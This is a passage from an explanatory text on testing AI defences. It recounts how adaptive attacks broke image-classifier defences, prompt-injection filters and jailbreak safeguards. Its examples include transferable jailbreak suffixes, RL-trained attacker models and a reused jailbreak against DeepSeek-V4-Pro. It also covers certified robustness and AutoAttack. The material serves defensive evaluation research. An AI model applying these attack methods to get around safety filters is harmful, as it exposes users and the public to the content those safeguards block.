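The researchers used a different remedy for each cause. Some defences contained abrupt steps with no gradient, so the researchers ran the real defence forwards and used a smooth approximation only to calculate the gradient. Where a defence altered each picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences used such long chains of calculation that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large, so the researchers reformulated the problem to avoid the chain.

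One of the nine defences replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter values, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on small photographs when an attacker could shift each value by about eight brightness steps, but the adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

The designers also combined this encoding with *adversarial training*, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. They reported 80% for the combination, but the adaptive attack reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust.

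The designers' own results suggested that their white-box attack was too weak. Adversarial examples copied from a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80% despite having far more information.

Another team had protected a classifier by randomly resizing and padding each picture. The team dismissed as "computationally impossible" an attack that accounted for more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The two defences whose claims survived both used adversarial training, and their claims were more modest. The better-known one kept 47% accuracy under attack.

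Designers then began to test adaptively. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that underwent such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, when they re-tested 13 defences from three leading conferences using only known techniques, they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not adapted it to their own.

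One of the 13 defenses kept only the strongest signals in each layer of a network and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture could switch which signals survived and make the output jump, so the gradient was useless beyond a very short distance. The designers had tested their defense with attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture, which smoothed out the jumps. In the version with adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

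Some defences fail for reasons other than gradient masking. One tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to a picture and measuring how the classifier's scores changed. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks tend to produce pictures that the classifier either labels with unusually high confidence or comes close to labelling differently, and the detector caught both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues searched instead for altered pictures whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another category. The classifier mislabelled all of these, and the detector caught none of them.

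Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how many defences fail in general. They acknowledged that some of the ideas could work in another form. Their main conclusion was that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Researchers have since automated parts of the process, using AutoAttack for image classifiers and language models that write and revise attacks on other language models.

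### Signs of a weak attack

A reader of a test report can often tell that the attacks used were weak, even though they can't know which attacks nobody tried. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a list of checks for this, many of which compare two attacks where one should in theory do better than the other.

| Comparison | What a sound attack should show |
|---|---|
| Many small steps or a single step | Many steps succeed more often |
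| Twice as many steps or the original number | No difference, because the search had already finished |
| A larger allowed change or a smaller one | The larger change succeeds more often |
| No limit on the change | The attack always succeeds |
| White-box or black-box access | White-box attacks succeed more often |
| A guided search or many random changes | The guided search succeeds more often |
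| The same attack on a model known to be weak | The attack succeeds |

Giving an attack more computation should raise its success rate until the rate levels off. If a hundred search steps do no better than one, the search is probably stuck. If the success rate is still climbing when the tester stops, the search ended too early and the reported robustness is too high. When each pixel can change by at most eight brightness levels, white-box attacks usually level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, but researchers have found cases that took a million.

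Running an attack with no limit on how much it can change a picture is a useful check because an attacker allowed to shift each pixel value by half the brightness range can turn any picture plain grey. No classifier can tell what a grey picture originally showed, so accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If it stays higher, something is wrong with the attack.

These checks can expose a weak attack, but passing them doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues say that a worthless defence could pass all of them, and that some of the best defences of the time missed a few. They also estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-evaluated existing ones. Re-testing takes effort, and Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

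### Twelve language-model defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that research on language models had forgotten these lessons. Many designers tested their defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks or prompt injections. Others ran a general-purpose attack with little computing power and didn't adapt it. The team re-tested 12 defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero for attackers, and used four kinds of attack:

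- Gradient attacks adapt the step-by-step image method to text. They are slow and unreliable, because words can't change by small amounts. One standard version makes 256,000 queries to tune an addition of just 20 tokens (words or parts of words).
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an attack, sees the target's response and a score, and tries again. Training makes the successful approaches more common. The attacking model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
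- In a search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts so far, using up to 800 queries for each goal.
- More than 500 people attacked the defences in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The team chose whichever of these it expected to work best on each defence. The table gives the highest success rates that it highlights.

| Defence | How it works | Success under adaptive attack |
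|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction found by computer search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injections | 96% |
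| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter out suspected attacks | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspected attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret | Above 80% |
| MELON | Repeats the run with a harmless task and compares the actions | 95% |

Static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time. The success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. PromptGuard belongs to the same family of Meta filters as the one that stopped almost every ready-made jailbreak in Xin and colleagues' experiment.

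Nasr and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank the defences. They mostly kept the benchmark from each defence's original paper, so "success" means different things. For StruQ, it meant making the model print a chosen phrase, while for Data Sentinel, the figure is how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. PIGuard's 71% therefore doesn't show that it is the best of the twelve. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by an assistant using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 74% without a defence to 39%.

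The attack's success also depends on the underlying model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded only 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test this.

Static attacks never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, while the search attack succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time. A developer who added Spotlighting to this model and ran the static test would have seen no attacks succeed and might have credited the defence. Running the static test on the undefended model first, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, would have shown that it couldn't measure the defence's effect.

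As a group, human contestants did better than the automated search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario. The contestants had an advantage because many of them attacked each scenario independently, while the search ran only once. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search.

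Nasr and colleagues didn't try to measure how much effort it takes to break each defence. When their search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. That is well within an ordinary attacker's reach, so the objection that they tested an attacker with unusual resources is weak. A better objection is that the search had access to each filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally wouldn't have, but the contestants got past the filters with much less information.

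### A defence that held up better

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested seven older defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and found the same pattern. The most successful static attack on each system had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack.

They then introduced a defence called RETA, which trains an assistant to check whether each action it is about to take follows from the user's request. If the user asks for a list of last month's payments, making a new payment doesn't follow from that request, however convincing an instruction in a document may be. The attacker can't rewrite the user's request, but can get past many earlier defences, which look for text that resembles an injection, by rewording the text until it no longer does.

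Six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 32.1% of the time on average without a defence and 2.9% with RETA. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the average fell from 14.2% to 3.8%. With RETA, no single attack succeeded more than 7.5% of the time on either model. The defended Qwen assistant completed 55.8% of users' tasks while under attack, compared with 57.5% without the defence.

These results are much better than those of the twelve earlier defences, but the attacks may have been weak. He and colleagues built the adaptive test from 40 cases per model, chosen because a simple fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model. An adaptive attacker can start from that fixed attack, so a strong one should have succeeded in nearly all of these cases. The best adaptive attack on the undefended Qwen model succeeded in only 57.5%. Against MetaSecAlign, none of the six adaptive attacks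 exceeded 25%, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on a larger model.

The search attack had 200 queries per case, a quarter of the number Nasr and colleagues allowed. Its instructions listed what the attacker could observe but didn't explain how RETA works. With only 40 attacks in the sample, even a defence that stopped all of them could have a true failure rate of about 7%. Until other researchers attack RETA with full knowledge of its design, the low attack success rates remain weak evidence of robustness.

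### Proofs that limit robustness from below

A mathematical proof can give a lower limit on robust accuracy by showing that no change within a certain distance will alter the classifier's answer, a guarantee called *certified robustness*. If a proof covers 49 of 100 correctly classified pictures and an attack within the same distance fools 35, the robust accuracy is between 49% and 65%.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved such a guarantee for a method that works even on large classifiers. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change smaller than R can alter the answer,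 where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The guarantee works because an attacker who changes the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. A change of size r shifts the cloud by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, every vote that changes goes from the winner to the runner-up. The winner's share then falls to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and the runner-up's rises to Φ(−1.28 + r/σ). Both shares are 50% when r reaches 0.64, so the winner stays ahead for any smaller change.

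The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for changes smaller than 0.5. An attacker could reach that limit by shifting one value by half the brightness range, or by shifting every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture by a third of a brightness step. The common pixel rule allows eight steps per value, a total size of about 12, so the certificate covers only a small part of what that rule permits.

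*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions of the method that protect regions of other shapes, and work that found limits to the approach. The guarantee is also probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes. The program estimates the vote shares from a sample, so there is a small chance of error.

Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs apply only to the particular pictures examined, not to new ones. Attackers may also get around a proof, without disproving it, by making changes it doesn't cover. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions the "Shadow Attack", which defeats certified defences by making changes larger than the certified distance while keeping the picture looking natural.

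No comparable guarantee exists for a chatbot that accepts any message. Smoothing protects a region around a known input, but a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to any particular message. Words also don't vary on a continuous scale as brightness does, and adding or removing "not" can reverse the meaning of a request.

A chatbot's answers are also harder to tally. A classifier gives each noisy copy of an input one of a fixed set of labels, but a chatbot can word a harmful answer in countless ways, and somebody has to judge which answers are harmful. Checking every possible message is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 messages of just 20 tokens.

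A developer can still guarantee some things about an assistant's actions by restricting how it works. Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which plan the assistant's steps before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the attacks in their test would certainly have failed. If the plan is to open an email and summarise it, nothing in the email can add a step that sends money, although it might still distort the summary. This approach only suits tasks whose steps the assistant can plan in advance, so it wouldn't work for a user who asks the assistant to read an email and follow the instructions in it.

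## How far an attack on one model works on another

Designing an adaptive attack usually takes many attempts on the system under test. Attackers who can't make that many attempts, or who don't want the provider to notice hundreds of failures, can develop the attack on a different model, such as one they have downloaded, and then try it on the target system. An attack *transfers* if it also works on a model it wasn't made for.

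### Two linear classifiers

Model A is the linear classifier from earlier, which takes 10,000 pixels as input and has weights of +0.01 or −0.01. Model B has weights of the same size, but some of their signs differ from A's. An attacker who knows only A's weights shifts every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers A's score, for a total drop of 2.

On model B, each pixel where the signs agree lowers the score by 0.0002, and each pixel where they disagree raises it by 0.0002. If ρ is the share of signs that agree minus the share that disagree, B's score falls by

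0.0002 × 10,000 × ρ = 2ρ

Suppose 55% of the signs agree and 45% disagree, so that ρ = 0.1. The 5,500 agreeing pixels lower B's score by 1.1 and the other 4,500 raise it by 0.9, so the score falls by 0.2. That is ten times the typical effect of random changes (0.02), but only a tenth of what an attacker who knew B's weights could achieve.

An attacker who has never seen model B can therefore fool it on any picture that scores less than 0.2 above the threshold. But a tester who relied on this attack would greatly overestimate B's robustness. Suppose B classifies every picture correctly, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 2 above the threshold. The attack made for A fools B on 10% of the pictures, so the tester reports a robust accuracy of 90%, even though an attack made for B would fool it on essentially all of them.

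If a coin toss had decided each of B's signs, ρ would typically be about 0.01, positive or negative. The attack made for A would then move B's score by about 0.02, no more than random noise does, and half the time the move would be in the harmless direction. When an attack made for one model moves another's score in the harmful direction much more than noise does, the two models must have something in common.

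### Why attacks carry over between classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples and, in the same work, noticed that they can transfer from one model to another. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues tested this transfer between different types of machine learning as well as between neural networks. According to the 2020 survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, they found that every type they tested was vulnerable to attacks made for another model of the same type.

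Attacks may transfer between models because the models learned from similar data. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that for some simple classifiers, certain properties of the data guarantee transfer. They also gave examples in which attacks don't transfer. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports transfer between networks trained on different datasets. Similar data could still be the cause, because two separate collections of handwritten digits contain much the same strokes.

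Models may also pick up the same features from their data. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that different models tend to learn similar *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the right label but that a small change can reverse. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reported a finding that fits this account. Adding a single faint pattern to pictures makes a network misclassify most of them, and such patterns also worked well on other networks. Since the same pattern is added to every picture, it can't depend on the peculiarities of one picture.

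Another explanation concerns the *decision boundary*, which separates inputs that get one label from those that get another. If two classifiers have boundaries in nearly the same place, a change that pushes a picture across one will often push it across the other. Tramèr and Papernot's team measured the boundaries of different models and found them close together in every kind of direction, including directions no attacker would choose. They also estimated that adversarial examples span about 25 dimensions, meaning that an attacker can combine about 25 independent changes, and that two models share a significant fraction of these dimensions.

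Demontis and colleagues added in 2019 that transfer depends on how complex the models are and how similar their gradients are. For the two linear classifiers, ρ equals this similarity, because the gradient of a linear score is its list of weights. A deep network's gradient changes from picture to picture, so no single number measures how similar two deep networks' gradients are.

These explanations are compatible. Similar data can lead models to rely on similar features, which puts their boundaries in similar places. The classifier studies show that all of this tends to occur together, but not how much each part contributes.

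How well an attack carries over also depends on the attacker's goal. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that attacks meant to cause any wrong label carried over easily between large image classifiers, but attacks meant to cause one particular wrong label almost never produced that label on another model. Many more of these targeted attacks carried over when the researchers developed each one on several models at once. They used such attacks to fool Clarifai.com, a commercial service to which they had only black-box access.

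The linear example helps explain why several models are better than one. Suppose an attacker has nine models, each of which independently shares 55% of its signs with model B, and follows the majority sign for each pixel. The majority matches B on about 62% of the pixels, which raises ρ to 0.24 and the effect on B's score from 0.2 to 0.49, a gain that nine near-identical models would not bring.

In practice, transferred attacks also often understate how vulnerable a model is. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) notes that several defences resisted attacks carried over from other models but failed against white-box attacks. The road-sign stickers that mostly failed on commercial cars may be another example, since Wang and colleagues had computed them using openly available detectors. An attacker with access to a car's own software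 might have done better, but nobody outside the companies could test this.

### A suffix for every chatbot?

Whether an attack on one model works on another became a more urgent question with language models, because the most widely used systems are closed but many people can download an open one. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for a *suffix*, a short string of apparent nonsense that a user adds to a harmful request. Their program, the 256,000-query gradient attack mentioned in the previous section, replaces one token at a time to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

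To find suffixes that would work widely, the team ran the search on 25 harmful requests and several open models at once. It then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 other requests. The table shows how often a model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

| Model | No attack | One suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
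| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM 2 figures aren't comparable with the rest, because the team checked eight answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

"Universal" here means that the suffixes work both for many different requests and on many different models. They did work for many requests. One that the team developed on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, succeeded for 98% of new requests on that model. The claim that they work on many models was weaker from the start, as the Claude 2 row shows.

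The choice of source models also affected each target differently. Suffixes developed only on Vicuna models succeeded at best 2.6% of the time on Claude 1 and 34.5% on GPT-4. Adding Guanaco, another open family, to the search raised the rate on Claude 1 to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 29.1%. In one search, success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then declined, probably because the suffix had become too closely fitted to its source models.

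*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) disputes the claim that these triggers work across models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) cites it as evidence that attacks transfer inconsistently, especially to models trained heavily for safety or trained on people's preferences between answers. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reported similar transfer failures with images designed to jailbreak models that read both images and text.

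Measurements support the sceptics about suffixes. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) compared a program trained on other models to write suffixes with a suffix search run directly on each model, allowing both 512 tries per request.

| Model under attack | Suffixes learned on other models | Suffixes developed on this model |
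|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23% | 85% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 8% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 53% |

A tester who used only the ready-made suffixes would have judged Llama almost immune and by far the safest of the three. Llama was also the safest under the direct search, which still broke it on more than half of the requests.

### What predicts transfer between language models

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the properties that let a suffix work on requests other than the one it was developed for. On each of four small models, they developed 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

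The team compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference is a *refusal direction*, and moving a model's activity along it makes the model more likely to refuse. Suffixes that pushed the activity further away from refusal worked on more requests. Similarity in meaning between two requests barely predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other.

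This was a correlation, so the researchers also changed the search to favour suffixes with a larger push. On one model, the best of six settings raised the share of successful combinations from 1.4% to 2.1%. The push therefore seems to be a cause of success, but increasing it helped only a little.

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. Transfer from Qwen to Llama was so rare that the team couldn't tell what influenced it.

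Angell and colleagues gave 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families the same 10,329 attacks, made by applying 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every attack ten times. The researchers then checked whether an attack's strength on one model, meaning how harmful and helpful the model's answers were on average, predicted its success on another.

They also measured how alike two models are. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that each model represents most similarly. Two models count as alike if their lists overlap, for example if both place a question about boiling eggs close to one about cooking pasta.

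When two models were very similar, an attack's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. When they were less similar, it was a good predictor for only some pairs. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. This result concerns whether the same attacks tend to work on both models, not how many attacks work, so two very similar models could both resist nearly every attack.

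To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers trained three models to imitate models from other families. They trained each "student" on its "teacher's" answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and, to preserve its safeguards, on its own refusals. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. In the largest pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, whether they were ready-made jailbreaks or new suffixes developed on the student.

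The experiment is stronger evidence than the classifier studies because the researchers changed the training data and transfer changed with it. It also supports Zou and colleagues' suggestion that their suffixes did well on GPT models because Vicuna had trained on ChatGPT's answers. However, three pairs are a small sample, and transfer didn't rise in step with the similarity score, which reflects only one layer of each network.

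The training used only harmless questions, so an attacker could collect a closed model's answers to such questions and build a better stand-in for it without sending anything that a filter would flag. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should also rely on safeguards outside the model, such as filters, which they can update independently of it.

### From small open models to a commercial system

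Limbach and colleagues also tested transfer to a commercial service, GLM-5.3-Flash, a low-cost reasoning model behind a filter whose workings its provider doesn't disclose. Their attacker is a language model that learns by comparing messages that drew more harmful answers with messages that drew less harmful ones. They trained one copy against Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model, and another against GLM-5.3-Flash itself. Each copy then had 128 attempts at each request.

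The copy trained on Qwen succeeded on 92.5% of requests and the copy trained on GLM on 85.0%, while the strongest rival method reached 27.5%. A program judged the answers. When a person checked a sample, the estimated rates fell but remained high.

The attack trained on Qwen did slightly better against GLM than the one trained on GLM itself, which is the reverse of what we would expect from the linear example. Limbach and colleagues think this is because Qwen is easier to jailbreak, so the attacker had more successes to learn from during training. The gap is also only three of 40 test requests, and neither training run produced the best possible attack on GLM. Someone with access to GLM could also use the Qwen-trained attacker, so their strongest attack would be at least as strong.

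A trained attacker writes new messages for each request and gets many attempts, so only its general strategy has to transfer, while a fixed suffix has to work word for word. This may be why the Qwen-trained attacker did so well on GLM when ready-made suffixes failed on much smaller models.

This attacker transferred best between models of similar robustness and did worse in both directions when one model was much harder to break than the other. Ball and colleagues had found that attacks developed on the harder model had an advantage, but they tested a different kind of attack on a single pair of models. A tester therefore can't assume that an attack that works on a well-defended model will also be the best one for a weak model.

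The results don't cover the best-known closed systems. Limbach and colleagues had planned to include OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments even though it had granted them access for red teaming. They left out Anthropic's models for similar reasons.

### An old jailbreak on a new model

Attacks can transfer much more easily between successive models from one company. In May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct harmful request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's official API.

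| Attack | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 minutes | The user's message | 100% |
| A false claim of special authority | 45 minutes | The message and the system prompt | 99.6% |
| A false start to the model's own answer | 150 minutes | The message, the system prompt and the start of the answer | 99.6% |

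The attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject area. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were still useful.

The published jailbreak had circulated on social media for the earlier model, and the testers used it unchanged. It needed fewer resources and less access than the other two attacks. Struppek and colleagues infer that any updates to the safeguards had failed to fix a weakness that was already public.

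The old jailbreak is a static test, but here it would have been enough to warn the developer. Running known jailbreaks for a company's previous models on its next one takes minutes and should come before more elaborate testing. The timing matters most for a model with public weights, because later repairs don't reach copies already downloaded.

This result isn't enough to conclude that jailbreaks generally carry over this well. A company often reuses data and training methods from one version to the next, so two of its models are likely to be much more alike than models from different companies. The result doesn't show whether the same message would work on a Qwen or Llama model.

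### What an attacker needs and what a fair test needs

An attacker needs only one attack that carries over. Suppose 100 published jailbreaks each have an independent 3% chance of working on a new model. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A tester who ran all 100 and reported the average success rate would report about 3%, which understates the risk because an attacker can discard the failures and keep using any jailbreak that works.

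Comparing models fairly is harder, because the attacks have to be equally strong against each one. Suppose a tester develops an attack on linear model A and runs it on A, on B with ρ = 0.1, and on C with ρ = 0.5. All three models classify every picture correctly, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 2 above the threshold, so each is equally easy to fool with an attack developed on the model itself. But the attack developed on A fools A on essentially every picture, C on 50% and B on 10%. Ranking the models by these results measures how much each one resembles A, so a developer could rank higher by building a model unlike A, without making it any more robust.

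*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats direct and transferred attacks as different test conditions whose success rates may estimate different things. It likens mismatched tests to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Adding more patients or prompts would not make these comparisons meaningful.

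A tester can reduce the problem by developing attacks separately on each model with the same budget. Limbach and colleagues' results suggest also trying transferred attacks, since the direct search may miss an attack that an attacker trained against another model finds. Even then, equal budgets don't guarantee equally strong attacks, because a method may suit one model better than another.

Testers can also let the attacks differ between models and compare what it costs to break each one. FAR.AI did this for four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and found that the cost of reliably jailbreaking them varied by a factor of more than a hundred. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it ran, and it found no jailbreak that worked across requests for less than an estimated $14,000. That figure also depends on which attacks FAR.AI tried. A cheaper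 one may exist, and somebody may have already developed it on another model.

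## Whether an adversarial test can be standardised

A standard test should give the same result whoever runs it, and it should let a buyer compare one product with another. For AI models, the simplest candidate is a published list of attacks that every developer runs before release. The argument against it has four premises:

1. A standard test treats every model alike.
2. The inputs that best expose one model are not those that best expose another.
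3. Developers can train a model against a published set of inputs.
4. A new defence changes which attack is strongest.

Therefore, no fixed set of inputs measures worst-case robustness across models.

### How well the premises hold

A standardised test can use the same list of attacks on every model, as a school gives all its pupils the same written paper. It can also use the same search program to look for each model's own weaknesses, as an oral examiner asks each pupil different questions but follows the same rules and allows the same time. The argument doesn't rule out a standard of this second kind.

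Different models generally have different worst inputs, judging by how poorly many attacks transfer. Closely related models can be an exception, as the old DeepSeek jailbreak showed. Tests of natural robustness don't depend on finding each model's worst inputs. Rain or a dirty lens isn't chosen to exploit a particular classifier's weaknesses, so every classifier can be tested on the same set of blurred pictures.

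There is evidence that the filters that screen requests to language models become fitted to published inputs. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of these filters on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of the 145 prompts written for the study. The new prompts also differed in style, and about half of them presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, so they may have been harder to classify. An IBM filter's accuracy was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a widely used detector scored perfectly on a test set that overlapped with public data, and treats this as evidence of memorisation.

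A list of test prompts can lose its value even if developers don't cheat. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, points out that developers fix the weaknesses that known prompts reveal, which leaves a model "seemingly safe" on the old test. The model has become safer against those prompts, but its score is no longer a good guide to how it handles other prompts.

Tests defined by a rule instead of a list largely avoid this problem. If the rule is that no pixel may change by more than eight brightness steps, a developer who trains a classifier to withstand every allowed change has produced the robustness the test is meant to measure.

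Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, and no single strategy would have been enough for all of them. This strongly supports the premise that new defences can need new attacks. Mathematical proofs of robustness avoid this problem because they don't depend on finding the strongest attack. A test can also avoid it by accepting only the kinds of defence against which a known attack works reliably.

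The conclusion therefore holds for fixed inputs. Models differ too much for a single list to work for all of them, even at one point in time, and training and new defences make the list less informative over time. But a standard can specify other things, such as the search program, the rule for renewing the inputs, or the amount of effort an attacker may use.

### Standardising the search

Researchers have come closest to a standard adversarial test with image classifiers. They fix how much an attacker may change a picture and run the same search program on every classifier, which produces different altered pictures for each one. The best-known program is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They had found that even designers who tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines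 could test their defences badly, partly because common attacks have settings that need tuning for each defence. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every classifier.

It combines four attacks and counts a picture as safe only if it survives all of them.

| Attack | What it searches for | Access | Fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with the usual loss | The highest loss within the limit | White-box | 100 steps |
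| APGD with a new loss | A particular wrong label within the limit | White-box | 100 steps for each of nine labels |
| FAB | The smallest change that gives a particular wrong label | White-box | 100 steps for each of nine labels |
| Square Attack | A wrong label, through random changes | Black-box | 5,000 queries |

APGD is a version of the step-by-step search described earlier that adjusts its step size automatically. The first step is twice the allowed change, so the search can move quickly across the permitted range. APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and more often after that. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best picture so far.

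The new loss deals with a common cause of gradient masking. The usual loss depends on the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose the scores for three labels are 5, 3 and 1, with the correct label first. The classifier turns these scores into a probability of about 87% for the correct label. If its designer multiplies every score by 100, all its decisions stay the same, but the probability is now so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to exactly that. The gradient then becomes zero. Croce and Hein's alternative is

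L = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the correct label, z_other is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, L is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong label at a time.

The four attacks are useful together because each fails on different classifiers. The table shows how accurately three published classifiers label small photographs under each attack.

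| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.3% | 79.3% | 93.5% |
| APGD with the usual loss | 79.7% | 40.0% | 89.5% |
| APGD with the new loss | 41.2% | 32.3% | 0.0% |
| FAB | 40.7% | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| Square Attack | 48.0% | 20.4% | 35.8% |
| All four together | 40.2% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Designers' own figure | 43.2% | 52.4% | 31.4% |

A tester who used only the first attack would have thought classifiers A and C were almost perfectly robust. FAB was the strongest single attack on A but had no effect on B.

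Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic image classifiers. Robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported for 48 of the classifiers, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. On the remaining classifier, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the designers' result, which had taken far more computation.

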